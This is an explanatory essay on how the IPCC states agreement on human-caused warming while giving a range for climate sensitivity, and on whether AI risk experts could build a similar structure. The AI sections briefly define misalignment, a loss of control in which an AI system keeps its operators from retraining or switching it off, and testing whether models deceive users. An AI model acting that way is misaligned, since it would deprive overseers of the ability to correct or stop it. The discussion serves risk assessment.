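# Agreement on the cause of global warming, disagreement on climate sensitivity, and whether AI risk experts could build the same structure

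## What climate scientists agree on, what they give as a range, and why AI is compared with it

Global warming is the long-term rise in Earth's average surface temperature. Climate scientists agree that human activity has caused it, mainly by adding carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases to the air. They give a wide range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Governments get both findings from one source, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which states how certain each one is.

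Some people concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) would like a similar structure. Experts on those risks disagree, often by large factors, about how likely the worst outcomes are. They may still agree on a good deal, and they might be able to write down that agreement separately and put numbers on the remaining disputes, as climate scientists have done.

### How added carbon dioxide warms the planet

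Sunlight warms Earth's surface, and the surface sends energy back out as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases, chiefly water vapour, carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and ozone, absorb much of that radiation and emit infrared in all directions, including downwards. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, air gets colder with height, and colder gas radiates more weakly, so less energy escapes to space than the surface would lose without these gases. This is the greenhouse effect, and it existed long before industry. Extra carbon dioxide strengthens it, so for a time less energy leaves the planet than arrives, and the surface and lower atmosphere warm until the two flows balance again.

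The definitions of recurring terms here follow *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (IPCC, 2021), the glossary to the physical-science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report.

Radiative forcing is the change that an outside factor makes to Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. An outside factor is one that is not itself a response of the climate, such as added carbon dioxide, a volcanic eruption or a change in the Sun's output. In the *Summary for Policymakers* of the same report, Allan, Arias and colleagues estimate the 2019 forcing from all human activity since 1750 at 2.72 watts per square metre, with a range of 1.96 to 3.48. Greenhouse gases raise this net figure, while aerosols, fine airborne particles that come largely from pollution, lower it.

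A feedback is a response to warming that increases or reduces further warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting ice uncovers darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, but their effect is harder to estimate. Feedbacks determine how much the temperature changes in response to a forcing, which is the initial push.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) combines the two in one number, the eventual global warming from a sustained doubling of carbon dioxide over its pre-industrial level. By 2019 the concentration had reached 410 parts per million, 47% above its level in 1750, so a doubling would mean roughly 560. The full warming is slow to arrive because the oceans take decades to adjust to a forcing, and their depths take centuries or even millennia. For shorter spans scientists use the transient climate response (TCR),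 the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising at a compound rate of 1% a year for 70 years. The TCR is lower than the ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat in year 70.

Neither number is a forecast, because scientists also need a scenario, an assumed course of human action, to project the temperature of an actual decade. Allan and colleagues give a very likely warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C by the last two decades of this century, relative to 1850–1900, under an intermediate emissions scenario, and 3.3 to 5.7 °C under a very high one. The difference between those two ranges reflects what people might do, not how well scientists understand the climate.

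Attribution means working out how much of a past change in climate each possible cause accounts for. Researchers must first detect the change, which means showing that it is larger than internal variability, the fluctuation that the climate system produces without any outside cause. They then compare the observed change with what each candidate cause, human or natural, should have produced.

### The IPCC's two findings

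The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It had 195 member governments in January 2024 and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature, and thousands of other experts review their drafts. The reports may present projections and the implications of different responses, but they do not tell governments what to do. The IPCC (2024) calls them "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive".

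The 2021 summary states, "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." IPCC scientists may state a finding as fact, without a probability, where they think the evidence allows it, and they did so here. The amount of warming is less certain. Allan and colleagues put the human-caused rise from 1850–1900 to 2010–2019 at 1.07 °C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C, all of which is well above zero.

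For ECS, the same scientists give a best estimate of 3 °C. They judge it likely that the true value lies between 2.5 and 4 °C, and very likely that it lies between 2 and 5 °C. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The scientists have high confidence in the lower limit of 2 °C but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C. The likely range has narrowed since the previous assessment, in 2013, which gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C and no best estimate.

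Scientists in the nineteenth century already suspected that burning fossil fuels could change the climate. In the opening chapter of its 2021 report, the IPCC describes human influence on warming as having gone from theory to established fact since systematic assessments began in the 1970s. The panel first called the warming itself unequivocal in 2007, and by 2021 it was using that word for the human contribution. Climate sensitivity remained a range throughout this period, so climate scientists evidently did not need a precise value for it before they treated the human cause as a fact.

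### What the experts on AI risk study

Most of the current debate about severe AI risk concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a chess program only plays chess.

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for a recurring scientific report on AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), lists examples of each.

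Malicious use, or misuse, means using AI for harmful purposes, such as committing fraud, manipulating people, carrying out cyberattacks, or getting help with biological and chemical weapons. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society. They include disruption of the labour market and a loss of human autonomy as people hand over more of their decisions to AI.

Malfunctions range from everyday unreliability to a possible loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Much of the worry about losing control starts from misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system may be only a nuisance if its operators notice the problem and can retrain it or switch it off. To cause a loss of control, it would also need the ability and the opportunity to keep them from doing so.

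Some of the risks on this list have already caused harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Fraud with AI-generated content is already happening. There are no past cases of an irreversible loss of control from which to estimate a rate.

No single profession covers all of AI risk. Machine-learning researchers build and train the models. Safety researchers, many of them trained in machine learning, look for dangerous behaviour and ways to prevent it. Governance scholars study the laws, institutions and international politics that shape what developers do, and forecasters estimate the probability of future events and later check how accurate they were. Journalists or officials who refer to "AI risk experts" may mean any of these people, and surveys of them produce very different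 estimates. The right group to ask also depends on the question. For example, whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus is partly a question for virologists.

### Sharing a cause while disputing its size

Political scientists call expert groups that guide governments through problems of this kind epistemic communities. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in some domain and can claim with authority to have policy-relevant knowledge in it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, notions of validity (tests for judging whether knowledge is sound) and a policy enterprise (a set of problems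 to which they apply their skills in the hope of improving human welfare).

Haas did not expect such people to agree on everything. He wrote that when new information arrives, they may argue intensely before they settle on a new consensus. This is possible because people can firmly share a belief about what causes what while disagreeing about the size of the effect. For example, one climate scientist might bet on a sensitivity of 2.5 °C and another on 4 °C. Both accept that carbon dioxide causes forcing, which causes warming. They disagree mainly about the strength of the feedbacks, and they would accept much the same measurements as reasons to change their minds.

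It is less clear how much the experts must agree on. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and found several factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and political rivals and had influence despite their divisions. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the factions are easy to see. The breadth of the original concept of an epistemic community is also mildly encouraging. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most later research had applied the concept narrowly to groups of scientists, but Haas had left room for any profession with a strong enough claim to knowledge that society values, which would include lawyers and forecasters.

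Haas's definition fits the AI case awkwardly in one respect, which is that members of an epistemic community share values. Members of a profession may share methods and knowledge without sharing values. In his scheme, economists as a whole are a profession, while the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community. By the same reasoning, machine-learning researchers look like a profession, and safety researchers look more like an epistemic community, since many of them chose the work because they already thought the danger serious. Agreement among safety researchers alone would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement that included their sceptical colleagues. Haas also cautioned that a consensus is accepted belief and may be wrong.

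The question is whether AI risk experts could, like climate scientists, state an agreed core of findings that nearly all of them accept, including those who disagree about magnitudes, and express the uncertainty around it in numbers. They would need shared causal beliefs, tests of evidence that the different professions all respect, and quantities defined tightly enough that two estimates refer to the same thing. ECS meets the last requirement because climate scientists fixed its definition. They use a separate measure, Earth system sensitivity, for the warming that results when slow changes such as the growth and retreat of ice sheets are included.

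Such a core would be useful in practice because, as Haas noted, governments have tended to settle technical issues on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into opposing camps.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, think the comparison with climate is apt. In the *Financial Times* in October 2023, they called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC, an independent body that would gather the science and set out what is and isn't known. Governments can copy the institution fairly quickly, but the IPCC assesses research that other people produced over many decades, and an AI panel would also depend on existing research.

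Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, expressed doubt on that point in his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*. He asked why there was no robust expert consensus on when transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive. His answer was that no field of experts was devoted to the topic, as climate science is to the climate. People who build AI systems are experts at building them, which is different work from predicting the pace of progress across the world or its effects on society.

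The objection is strong against any claim that experts have agreed on a date for transformative AI or on the probability of a catastrophe. It is weaker against claims about how AI systems behave and why. A researcher who declines to name a year for transformative AI can still test whether a current model deceives its users, and a colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated can repeat the experiment.

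## How warming is attributed to human activity

Earth's surface was about 1.06 °C warmer in 2010–2019 than in 1850–1900. Greenhouse gases, aerosols, the Sun, volcanoes and internal variability could all have contributed to that change, some by warming and others by cooling. Climate scientists separate these contributions with a method called fingerprinting. A cause's fingerprint is the pattern of change it should produce across the planet and over time. *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021) is the IPCC's assessment of this work.

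### Fingerprinting step by step

Researchers get the expected patterns from climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. They run a model from 1850 onwards and vary only one cause, such as the concentration of greenhouse gases, while holding the others at pre-industrial levels. The resulting temperature change, by place and year, is that cause's fingerprint. They do the same for aerosols and for natural factors. Each simulation also has random fluctuations, so researchers average many simulations, often from different models, to leave mainly the response to the cause.

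Researchers also need to know how far temperatures can drift without any outside cause. Thermometer records are too short to show this for changes that take a century, so researchers run climate models for long periods with no change in any outside factor. They use these control runs to estimate internal variability.

They then compare the patterns with the observations by linear regression, a statistical technique for fitting a sum of known patterns to data:

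observed change = (scaling factor 1 × pattern 1) + (scaling factor 2 × pattern 2) + … + internal variability

A scaling factor is the number by which researchers multiply a simulated pattern to best match the observations. If a model simulates 1.5 °C of warming from greenhouse gases and the best-fitting factor is 0.9, the warming attributable to greenhouse gases is 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35 °C. Each factor has a range of uncertainty because internal variability could resemble one of the patterns by chance.

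Researchers count a cause as detected when the whole range for its scaling factor lies above zero. If the range also includes one, the simulated response is about the right size, and they can attribute part of the observed change to that cause. A factor clearly below one means the model overestimated the response, and a factor clearly above one means it underestimated it. The regression therefore corrects for a model that is too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

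The method assumes that the effects of different causes add up, which Eyring and colleagues consider generally true of large-scale changes. It also works well only if those causes produce different patterns of change. Greenhouse gases and aerosols are hard to separate because industry has emitted both and they push temperature in opposite directions. For example, greenhouse warming of 1.5 °C with aerosol cooling of 0.4 °C gives the same total as warming of 1.3 °C with cooling of 0.2 °C. Scientists therefore know the total human-caused warming better than the separate contributions. When researchers ran the regression separately with 13 recent models, the estimates of the total were generally consistent, but the separate estimates for greenhouse gases and aerosols did not all agree, and the regression often failed to detect the effect of aerosols.

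The estimate of internal variability is a more serious weakness. If the models fluctuate too little, researchers may mistake natural drift for the effect of an outside cause. They check for this by comparing the control runs with the part of the observed record that the regression doesn't explain. Eyring and colleagues reported that some of the newest models fluctuate much more than their predecessors. In the five most variable models, natural drift approached half the size of the warming since the nineteenth century. Even in those models, the drift had a different pattern from warming due to outside causes. Too much variability in a model also makes human influence harder to detect, so an error in this direction makes attribution more cautious.

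Another objection is that some modelling groups adjust their models to reproduce the observed warming. Agreement between such a model and the record is weaker evidence, and Eyring and colleagues accept that researchers must temper their conclusions accordingly. Most of the models also use the same estimates of past forcing, so they could share an error. However, some researchers have attributed the warming by statistical analysis of the records, without a climate model, and obtained matching results.

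### Hasselmann's way of finding a weak signal

Klaus Hasselmann, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, set out the basis of fingerprinting in a 1979 paper. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for a significant temperature change at individual locations, where the weather can move the temperature by tens of degrees and hide a slow trend. Hasselmann proposed looking at the entire pattern of change. In Physics Today's *Climate modeling innovators are honored with half the physics Nobel* (2021), the atmospheric scientist Benjamin Santer traces the field of detection and attribution back to that paper. Hasselmann shared half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics with Syukuro Manabe, a pioneer of climate modelling.

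Looking for the predicted pattern is not enough, because some parts of it are much noisier than others. Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, derived the best way to weight them. Let g be the list of predicted changes, one for each place and time, and let C be the covariance matrix of internal variability, a table of how much each temperature fluctuates and how far the fluctuations go together. The weights f that give the highest ratio of signal to noise are

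f = C⁻¹g

If temperatures in different places fluctuate independently, each place's weight is its predicted change divided by the variance (the squared standard deviation) of its natural fluctuations. Suppose a model predicts 2 °C of warming in the Arctic, where the standard deviation is 2 °C, and 1 °C in the tropics, where it is 0.5 °C. The Arctic gets a weight of 2/2², or 0.5, and the tropics get 1/0.5², or 4. The tropics therefore get eight times the Arctic's weight, despite warming half as much. The weighted sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.2, compared with about 1.5 for the unweighted sum.

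Hasselmann also explained why researchers should specify the pattern in advance. A climate record contains thousands of numbers, and nearly all of their variation is irrelevant to the question. Testing the whole record for anything unusual includes all that noise and can miss even a strong signal. A predicted pattern lets researchers test a single combination of the numbers instead. Specifying it beforehand also keeps them from choosing a pattern after seeing the data.

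His derivation assumed that scientists knew both the pattern and the natural variability. He acknowledged that these were large assumptions, and that much of the early 1990s debate over whether anyone could yet detect human influence was really about natural variability. Hegerl (1997) similarly noted that optimal weighting beats simpler methods only if the estimate of variability is reliable enough.

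### Why the Sun is not the main cause

Greenhouse gases and the Sun cause clearly different patterns of temperature change at different heights in the atmosphere. A brighter Sun would warm both the troposphere, which is the lowest layer, and the stratosphere, which lies above it and reaches to about 50 km. More sunlight would heat the surface, and ozone in the stratosphere would absorb more ultraviolet radiation. *Possible impacts of a future grand solar minimum on climate* simulated the reverse case, a weaker Sun. Heating by sunlight dropped most near the top of the tropical stratosphere, by about 0.4 °C per day, partly because of ozone changes that the researchers imposed at the same time.

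Carbon dioxide warms the troposphere but cools the stratosphere. The stratosphere gains much of its heat when ozone absorbs sunlight, and it loses heat by emitting infrared radiation, much of which comes from carbon dioxide. Adding carbon dioxide makes the stratosphere better at radiating heat to space, so it cools. Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a simple model in 1967 to predict both the warming and the cooling, and predicted that the cooling would increase with height.

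Satellite measurements agree with them. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature*, examined six layers of the atmosphere between 1986 and 2022. The lowest, centred about 3 km up, warmed by 0.82 °C. The layer centred at 19 km cooled by 0.56 °C, the one at 30 km by 1.75 °C and the one at 45 km by 2.22 °C. Above 25 km, the cooling was more than ten times as large as the changes natural variability produced over the same length of time in control runs. Including these upper layers, which earlier fingerprint studies had left out, raised the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five.

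Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere. Eyring and colleagues concluded that ozone depletion, itself caused by human pollution, was the main reason the lower stratosphere cooled between 1979 and the mid-1990s. Cooling there is therefore poor evidence about carbon dioxide. Cooling in the upper stratosphere is better evidence. One study they assessed attributes about two-thirds of the human-caused cooling there since 1979 to greenhouse gases and one-third to ozone loss.

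Volcanoes do not fit the observed pattern either. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the stratosphere briefly warmed while the troposphere cooled, the opposite of the long-term trend. Natural fluctuations in the upper stratosphere also tend to warm some regions and cool others, whereas the observed cooling extends to all latitudes.

On average, climate models simulate too much warming in the upper troposphere over the tropics, by at least 0.1 °C per decade between 1979 and 2014. Scientists are still debating how much of the excess comes from errors in sea surface temperatures, in the assumed forcings or in the models' climate sensitivity. The excess is a reason to doubt the size of the models' response, but it does not support the solar explanation, which would require the upper stratosphere to have warmed.

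### How much warming each cause accounts for

Eyring and colleagues (2021) combined three studies that used different methods to estimate human-caused warming. The IPCC's figure of 1.07 °C is the average of the studies' best estimates, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.11 °C. For the range, the scientists chose the narrowest one, in steps of 0.1 °C, that covered the ranges of all three studies. Each study gave its range a probability of 90%, but the scientists judged the combined range only "likely", not "very likely", because all three studies might have underestimated the models' faults.

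Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, repeat the calculation every year with new data, using methods that closely follow the IPCC's. The table gives both sets of results.

| Contribution to warming since 1850–1900, in °C | 2010–2019, from Eyring and colleagues | 2016–2025, from Forster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All human influence | 1.07 (0.8 to 1.3) | 1.24 (1.0 to 1.5) |
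| Carbon dioxide, methane and other long-lived greenhouse gases | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.52 (1.1 to 2.0) |
| Aerosols, ozone and land use | −0.8 to 0.0 | −0.28 (−0.8 to 0.1) |
| Sun and volcanoes | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2) |
| Internal variability | −0.2 to 0.2 | no range given |
| Observed warming | 1.06 (0.88 to 1.21) | 1.26 (1.13 to 1.36) |

The ranges for observed warming are "very likely" ranges, and the others are "likely" ranges. Human influence accounts for essentially all of the observed warming in both periods. Greenhouse gases alone have probably caused more warming than has been observed, because aerosols have offset some of it. The range for greenhouse gases is twice as wide as the range for total human influence, another case where the total is known more precisely than its parts.

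Other IPCC scientists calculated the warming from estimates of radiative forcing and climate sensitivity instead of fitting patterns to the temperature record. Their totals were close to those in the attribution studies.

Internal variability matters more over short periods. In 2013 the IPCC reported that the surface had warmed by only about 0.05 °C per decade between 1998 and 2012, and almost no model simulations had shown warming that slow. Researchers later improved the sea surface data and filled gaps in the record, especially in the Arctic, which raised the figure to between 0.12 and 0.14 °C per decade. They attributed the remaining slowdown mainly to natural fluctuations in the Pacific, along with small volcanic eruptions and low solar activity. The ocean kept gaining heat throughout, and 2016–2020 became the warmest five-year period since at least 1850.

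Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C. They estimate that it rose by 0.27 °C per decade over 2016–2025, as greenhouse gas emissions reached a record level and aerosol cooling weakened. At that rate it will reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

### How the IPCC's statement changed from 1990 to 2021

The IPCC built up to its present finding over six reports, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC* compares their wording. In 1990 the panel wrote only that humans could raise the global temperature by adding greenhouse gases. It thought unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more, according to Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021). Scientists already understood the physics, but the warming by then was no larger than natural variability might have produced.

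By 1995 researchers had found fingerprints of human influence in records of both surface temperatures and the vertical structure of the atmosphere. Models also fitted the observations better once they included the cooling effect of sulphate aerosols. The IPCC wrote that year that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate," a statement that did not give the size of the influence.

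The IPCC's 2001 report judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. By then, scientists had a longer and better-checked temperature record, new model estimates of natural variability, and reconstructions from tree rings and other evidence in which the recent warming looked unusual for the past thousand years. The IPCC raised the probability to "very likely" in 2007, after researchers had found human influence on ocean heat, average continental temperatures and temperature extremes.

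In 2013, with more years of data and better models, the panel called it "extremely likely", a probability of at least 95%, that human influence had caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010. It also judged it virtually certain that internal variability alone could not explain the warming. The 2021 report dropped the probability and stated the human contribution as a fact. Down To Earth's *Humans have caused almost 100% of global warming, says new IPCC report* lists longer records, a stronger warming signal and better attribution techniques among the scientists' reasons for their greater certainty. The scientists could also attribute the warming since 1850–1900, whereas the 2013 report went back only to 1951.

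The claim kept changing over these 30 years, so the sequence does not show a single probability rising. The 1995 sentence was about whether humans influenced the climate at all. The 2001 and 2007 sentences were about whether greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming. The 2013 sentence was about all human influence, including the aerosols that offset part of the greenhouse effect. The IPCC started with a modest claim that its scientists could defend and made a stronger one when the evidence allowed, and AI experts could do the same.

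### The dispute over the 1995 wording

Government delegates negotiated the sentence about a discernible influence in Madrid in November 1995, against resistance from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Santer, lead author of the underlying chapter, revised it after the meeting in response to reviewers' comments.

In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, attacked the revisions in the *Wall Street Journal*. Seitz, who had taken no part in writing the report, alleged that someone had altered or deleted passages after the contributing scientists had accepted the text, and he called this a corruption of peer review. The missing passages included statements that no study had yet clearly attributed climate change to human causes.

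Santer and 40 other IPCC scientists replied in the same newspaper two weeks later. They wrote that the revisions were a response to comments from governments, individual scientists and non-governmental organisations, as IPCC rules required. They said they had removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had a summary at both the beginning and the end. They added that the chapter still devoted about a fifth of its length to uncertainties and that nobody had introduced a political bias.

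Seitz was right that the text had changed late in the process, but late revision was part of the procedure, and he did not show that the new text misrepresented the studies. Whether researchers knew enough about natural variability to rule it out as the cause of the warming was a real scientific question, and Hasselmann had called attention to it three years earlier. The 1995 report answered it with a cautious sentence, and later evidence has supported that conclusion.

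### Measuring the agreement

The IPCC's authors are a small fraction of the world's climate scientists, so other researchers have tried to measure how widely scientists accept the human cause. The best-known early attempt is *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), by Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science. She read 928 abstracts of papers published between 1993 and 2003 that a database listed under "global climate change". By her count, 75% accepted the human cause explicitly or implicitly, none rejected it, and the other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

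John Cook and colleagues examined 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 for *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, rated each abstract without seeing its authors' names. Of the abstracts, 66.4% took no position, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The often-quoted 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position.

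Critics object mainly to that last step, which leaves out two-thirds of the sample. They also object to what Cook and colleagues counted as an endorsement. Only 64 abstracts stated explicitly that humans had caused at least half of the warming, while 2,910 endorsed a human cause only by implication, for example by proposing to cut emissions to limit warming. David Legates and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'*, accepted only 41 abstracts, or 0.3% of the whole sample, as explicitly attributing at least half of the warming to humans.

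The 0.3% figure is also misleading, because scientists rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept. As a check, Cook and colleagues asked the scientists to rate their own papers and received ratings for 2,142. With the full text in mind, the scientists classed only 35.5% of the papers as taking no position, and 97.2% of the rest as endorsing human-caused warming. The criticism does show that a count of abstracts measures acceptance more than independent support. An ecologist who writes about warming and coral reefs, for example, has usually accepted other scientists' conclusion about the cause of the warming without testing it.

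*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (Mark Lynas and colleagues, 2021) updated the count using a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 papers published since 2012. In the sample, 892 papers endorsed the human cause, 4 were sceptical and 2,104 took no position. Since a random sample might miss a small number of dissenters, Lynas and colleagues also searched the full set for words typical of sceptical work and found 28 sceptical papers. The study has the same weakness as the earlier ones, but this search makes it unlikely that they overlooked a large body of sceptical research.

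Surveys avoid the problem of abstracts that state no position by asking scientists directly. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, invited 10,929 Earth scientists at universities and other institutions, and 2,780 answered. Of these, 91% agreed that the planet is warming mostly because of human activity. The figure was 98.7% among 153 respondents whose climate expertise the researchers had confirmed from their publications, and 100% among those with at least 20 recent climate papers. Only about a quarter of the invited scientists replied, so the 91% may be somewhat off for the profession as a whole. The rise with expertise is more informative, because it means that the remaining doubt was concentrated among scientists who did not study the climate themselves.

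## Why estimates of climate sensitivity stay wide

Nobody can measure equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) directly, because that would mean doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, keeping it there and waiting many centuries. Scientists instead calculate it from the forcing that doubled carbon dioxide causes and the strength of the feedbacks. They know the forcing fairly well but the feedbacks less well, and the calculation turns a moderate error in the feedbacks into a large error in ECS.

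### Forcing divided by feedback

The IPCC's 2021 report relates warming to Earth's energy budget with the equation

ΔN = ΔF + α × ΔT

Here ΔF is the radiative forcing and ΔT is the warming. ΔN is the change in Earth's energy imbalance, which is the energy arriving from the Sun minus the energy escaping to space. The net feedback parameter, α, is the change in that imbalance per degree of warming. It is negative because a warmer planet loses more energy to space.

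Warming stops when the imbalance returns to zero. Setting ΔN to zero and solving for the warming gives

ECS = −(forcing from doubled carbon dioxide) ÷ α

The 2021 report puts the forcing at 3.93 watts per square metre and α at −1.16 watts per square metre per °C. These values give an ECS of 3.93 ÷ 1.16, or 3.4 °C. The IPCC's overall best estimate of 3 °C is slightly lower because it is also based on other evidence.

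The IPCC's scientists obtained α by adding up separate responses to warming.

| Response to warming | Central estimate of its contribution to α | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Extra infrared emitted by a warmer planet (the Planck response) | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 |
| Water vapour, and the change of temperature with height | 1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Loss of reflective snow and ice | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
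| Clouds | 0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 |
| Net feedback | −1.16 | −1.81 to −0.51 |

If the Planck response acted alone, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by only 1.2 °C. The amplifying feedbacks cancel nearly two-thirds of the Planck response, so the planet has to warm almost three times as much to get rid of the same extra energy.

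The very likely range for the net feedback, α, extends 0.65 on either side of the central value of 1.16. At 1.81, the ECS is 3.93 ÷ 1.81, or 2.2 °C, which is 1.2 °C below the central estimate. At 0.51, it is 3.93 ÷ 0.51, or 7.7 °C, which is 4.3 °C above the central estimate. The differences are unequal because α is in the denominator, so reducing it from 1.16 to 0.51 more than doubles the ECS. A symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution for α therefore produces a distribution for ECS with a long tail of high values.

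*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) argued that this shape is inevitable and that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do relatively little to reduce the probability of very large warming. The shape does follow from the division by α. But the claim about better knowledge looks too pessimistic for the 2021 values, since halving the error in α would lower the upper end from 7.7 to about 4.7 °C.

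The tail is also much shorter for the transient climate response (TCR), the warming at the moment of doubling. The IPCC approximates the ocean's continuing heat uptake by adding about 0.84 to the size of α in the denominator. The central value becomes 3.93 ÷ (1.16 + 0.84), or about 2.0 °C, and the two ends of the feedback range give 1.5 and 2.9 °C. Scientists can therefore be far more certain about the warming over several decades than about the eventual warming, which would take centuries to arrive in full if ECS were very high.

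### Why clouds cause most of the uncertainty

Clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping infrared radiation. Low, thick clouds mostly cool it, and high, thin ones mostly warm it. Rising temperatures can change the height, extent and brightness of clouds, and some of these changes amplify warming while others reduce it. The net cloud feedback is the sum of these partly opposing effects, so a modest error in one can greatly change the estimated total.

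Clouds are also hard to model because climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are usually tens of kilometres across or more. Most clouds are smaller than that, so modellers have to represent them with approximate formulas, and different groups choose different ones.

Varying only the cloud term across its very likely range, with everything else in the table at its central value, gives an ECS of 2.3 to 6.1 °C. Doing the same for the combined term for water vapour and the change of temperature with height gives 2.9 to 4.1 °C, even though that feedback is three times as strong as the cloud feedback.

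The IPCC reported in 2021 that the uncertainty in the cloud feedback had fallen by about half since its 2013 report. The main improvement was for low clouds over subtropical oceans, whose feedback the 2013 report had rated with low confidence. Researchers combined satellite observations with global models and detailed simulations of individual clouds, and found strong evidence that these clouds amplify warming. Researchers also have high confidence that high clouds rise and trap more heat as the planet warms. They are much less sure whether high clouds in the tropics also cover less area, which would let more heat escape.

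### Four decades at 1.5 to 4.5 °C

In 1979 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated the ECS at 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. It did not give the probability that the true value lay within that range. The IPCC's 2013 report gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but called it "likely", which allowed up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside it.

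In 2007 the IPCC gave a narrower range, 2 to 4.5 °C, and a best estimate of 3 °C. In 2013 its scientists lowered the bottom of the range back to 1.5 °C and gave no best estimate, because estimates based on the warming observed since the nineteenth century were lower than those from climate models.

Halving the uncertainty in climate sensitivity would save an average of $10 trillion if governments made the best possible use of the information, according to an estimate cited in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020). Earlier assessments had struggled because no single kind of evidence is conclusive and few scientists fully understand more than one or two kinds. The 2020 assessment, which had 25 authors and grew out of a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany, tried to address this problem.

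### Three kinds of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues first made sure that all their evidence bore on the same quantity, effective climate sensitivity. Scientists estimate it from the first 150 years after a sudden, hypothetical quadrupling of carbon dioxide, by extrapolating the warming to the point where the energy imbalance would reach zero and scaling the result to a doubling. This estimate is usually slightly below the true equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), but it is more relevant to the coming century, and researchers can get it from a climate model without simulating thousands of years.

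The first line of evidence was the physics of the individual feedbacks, shown in the table above. A sensitivity below 2 °C is hard to defend on this evidence, because several well-understood feedbacks would have to be weaker than they appear. The same evidence does little to rule out high values, because the long upper tail comes from this calculation.

Their second line of evidence was the warming since the nineteenth century. Rearranging the energy equation gives α = (ΔN − ΔF) ÷ ΔT. To illustrate with round numbers close to recent estimates, if the planet has warmed by 1.2 °C under a forcing of 2.7 watts per square metre and has an imbalance of 0.8, then α is about −1.6 and the ECS is about 2.5 °C.

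This simple calculation probably gives too low an answer because of what climate scientists call the pattern effect. The western tropical Pacific has warmed considerably, while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little. Air rising over the warm western Pacific heats the upper air across the tropics. Over the eastern Pacific, this warmer air sits above cool surface air, which encourages low clouds that reflect sunlight. Scientists expect the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean to catch up over the coming centuries, and the extra clouds should then disappear.

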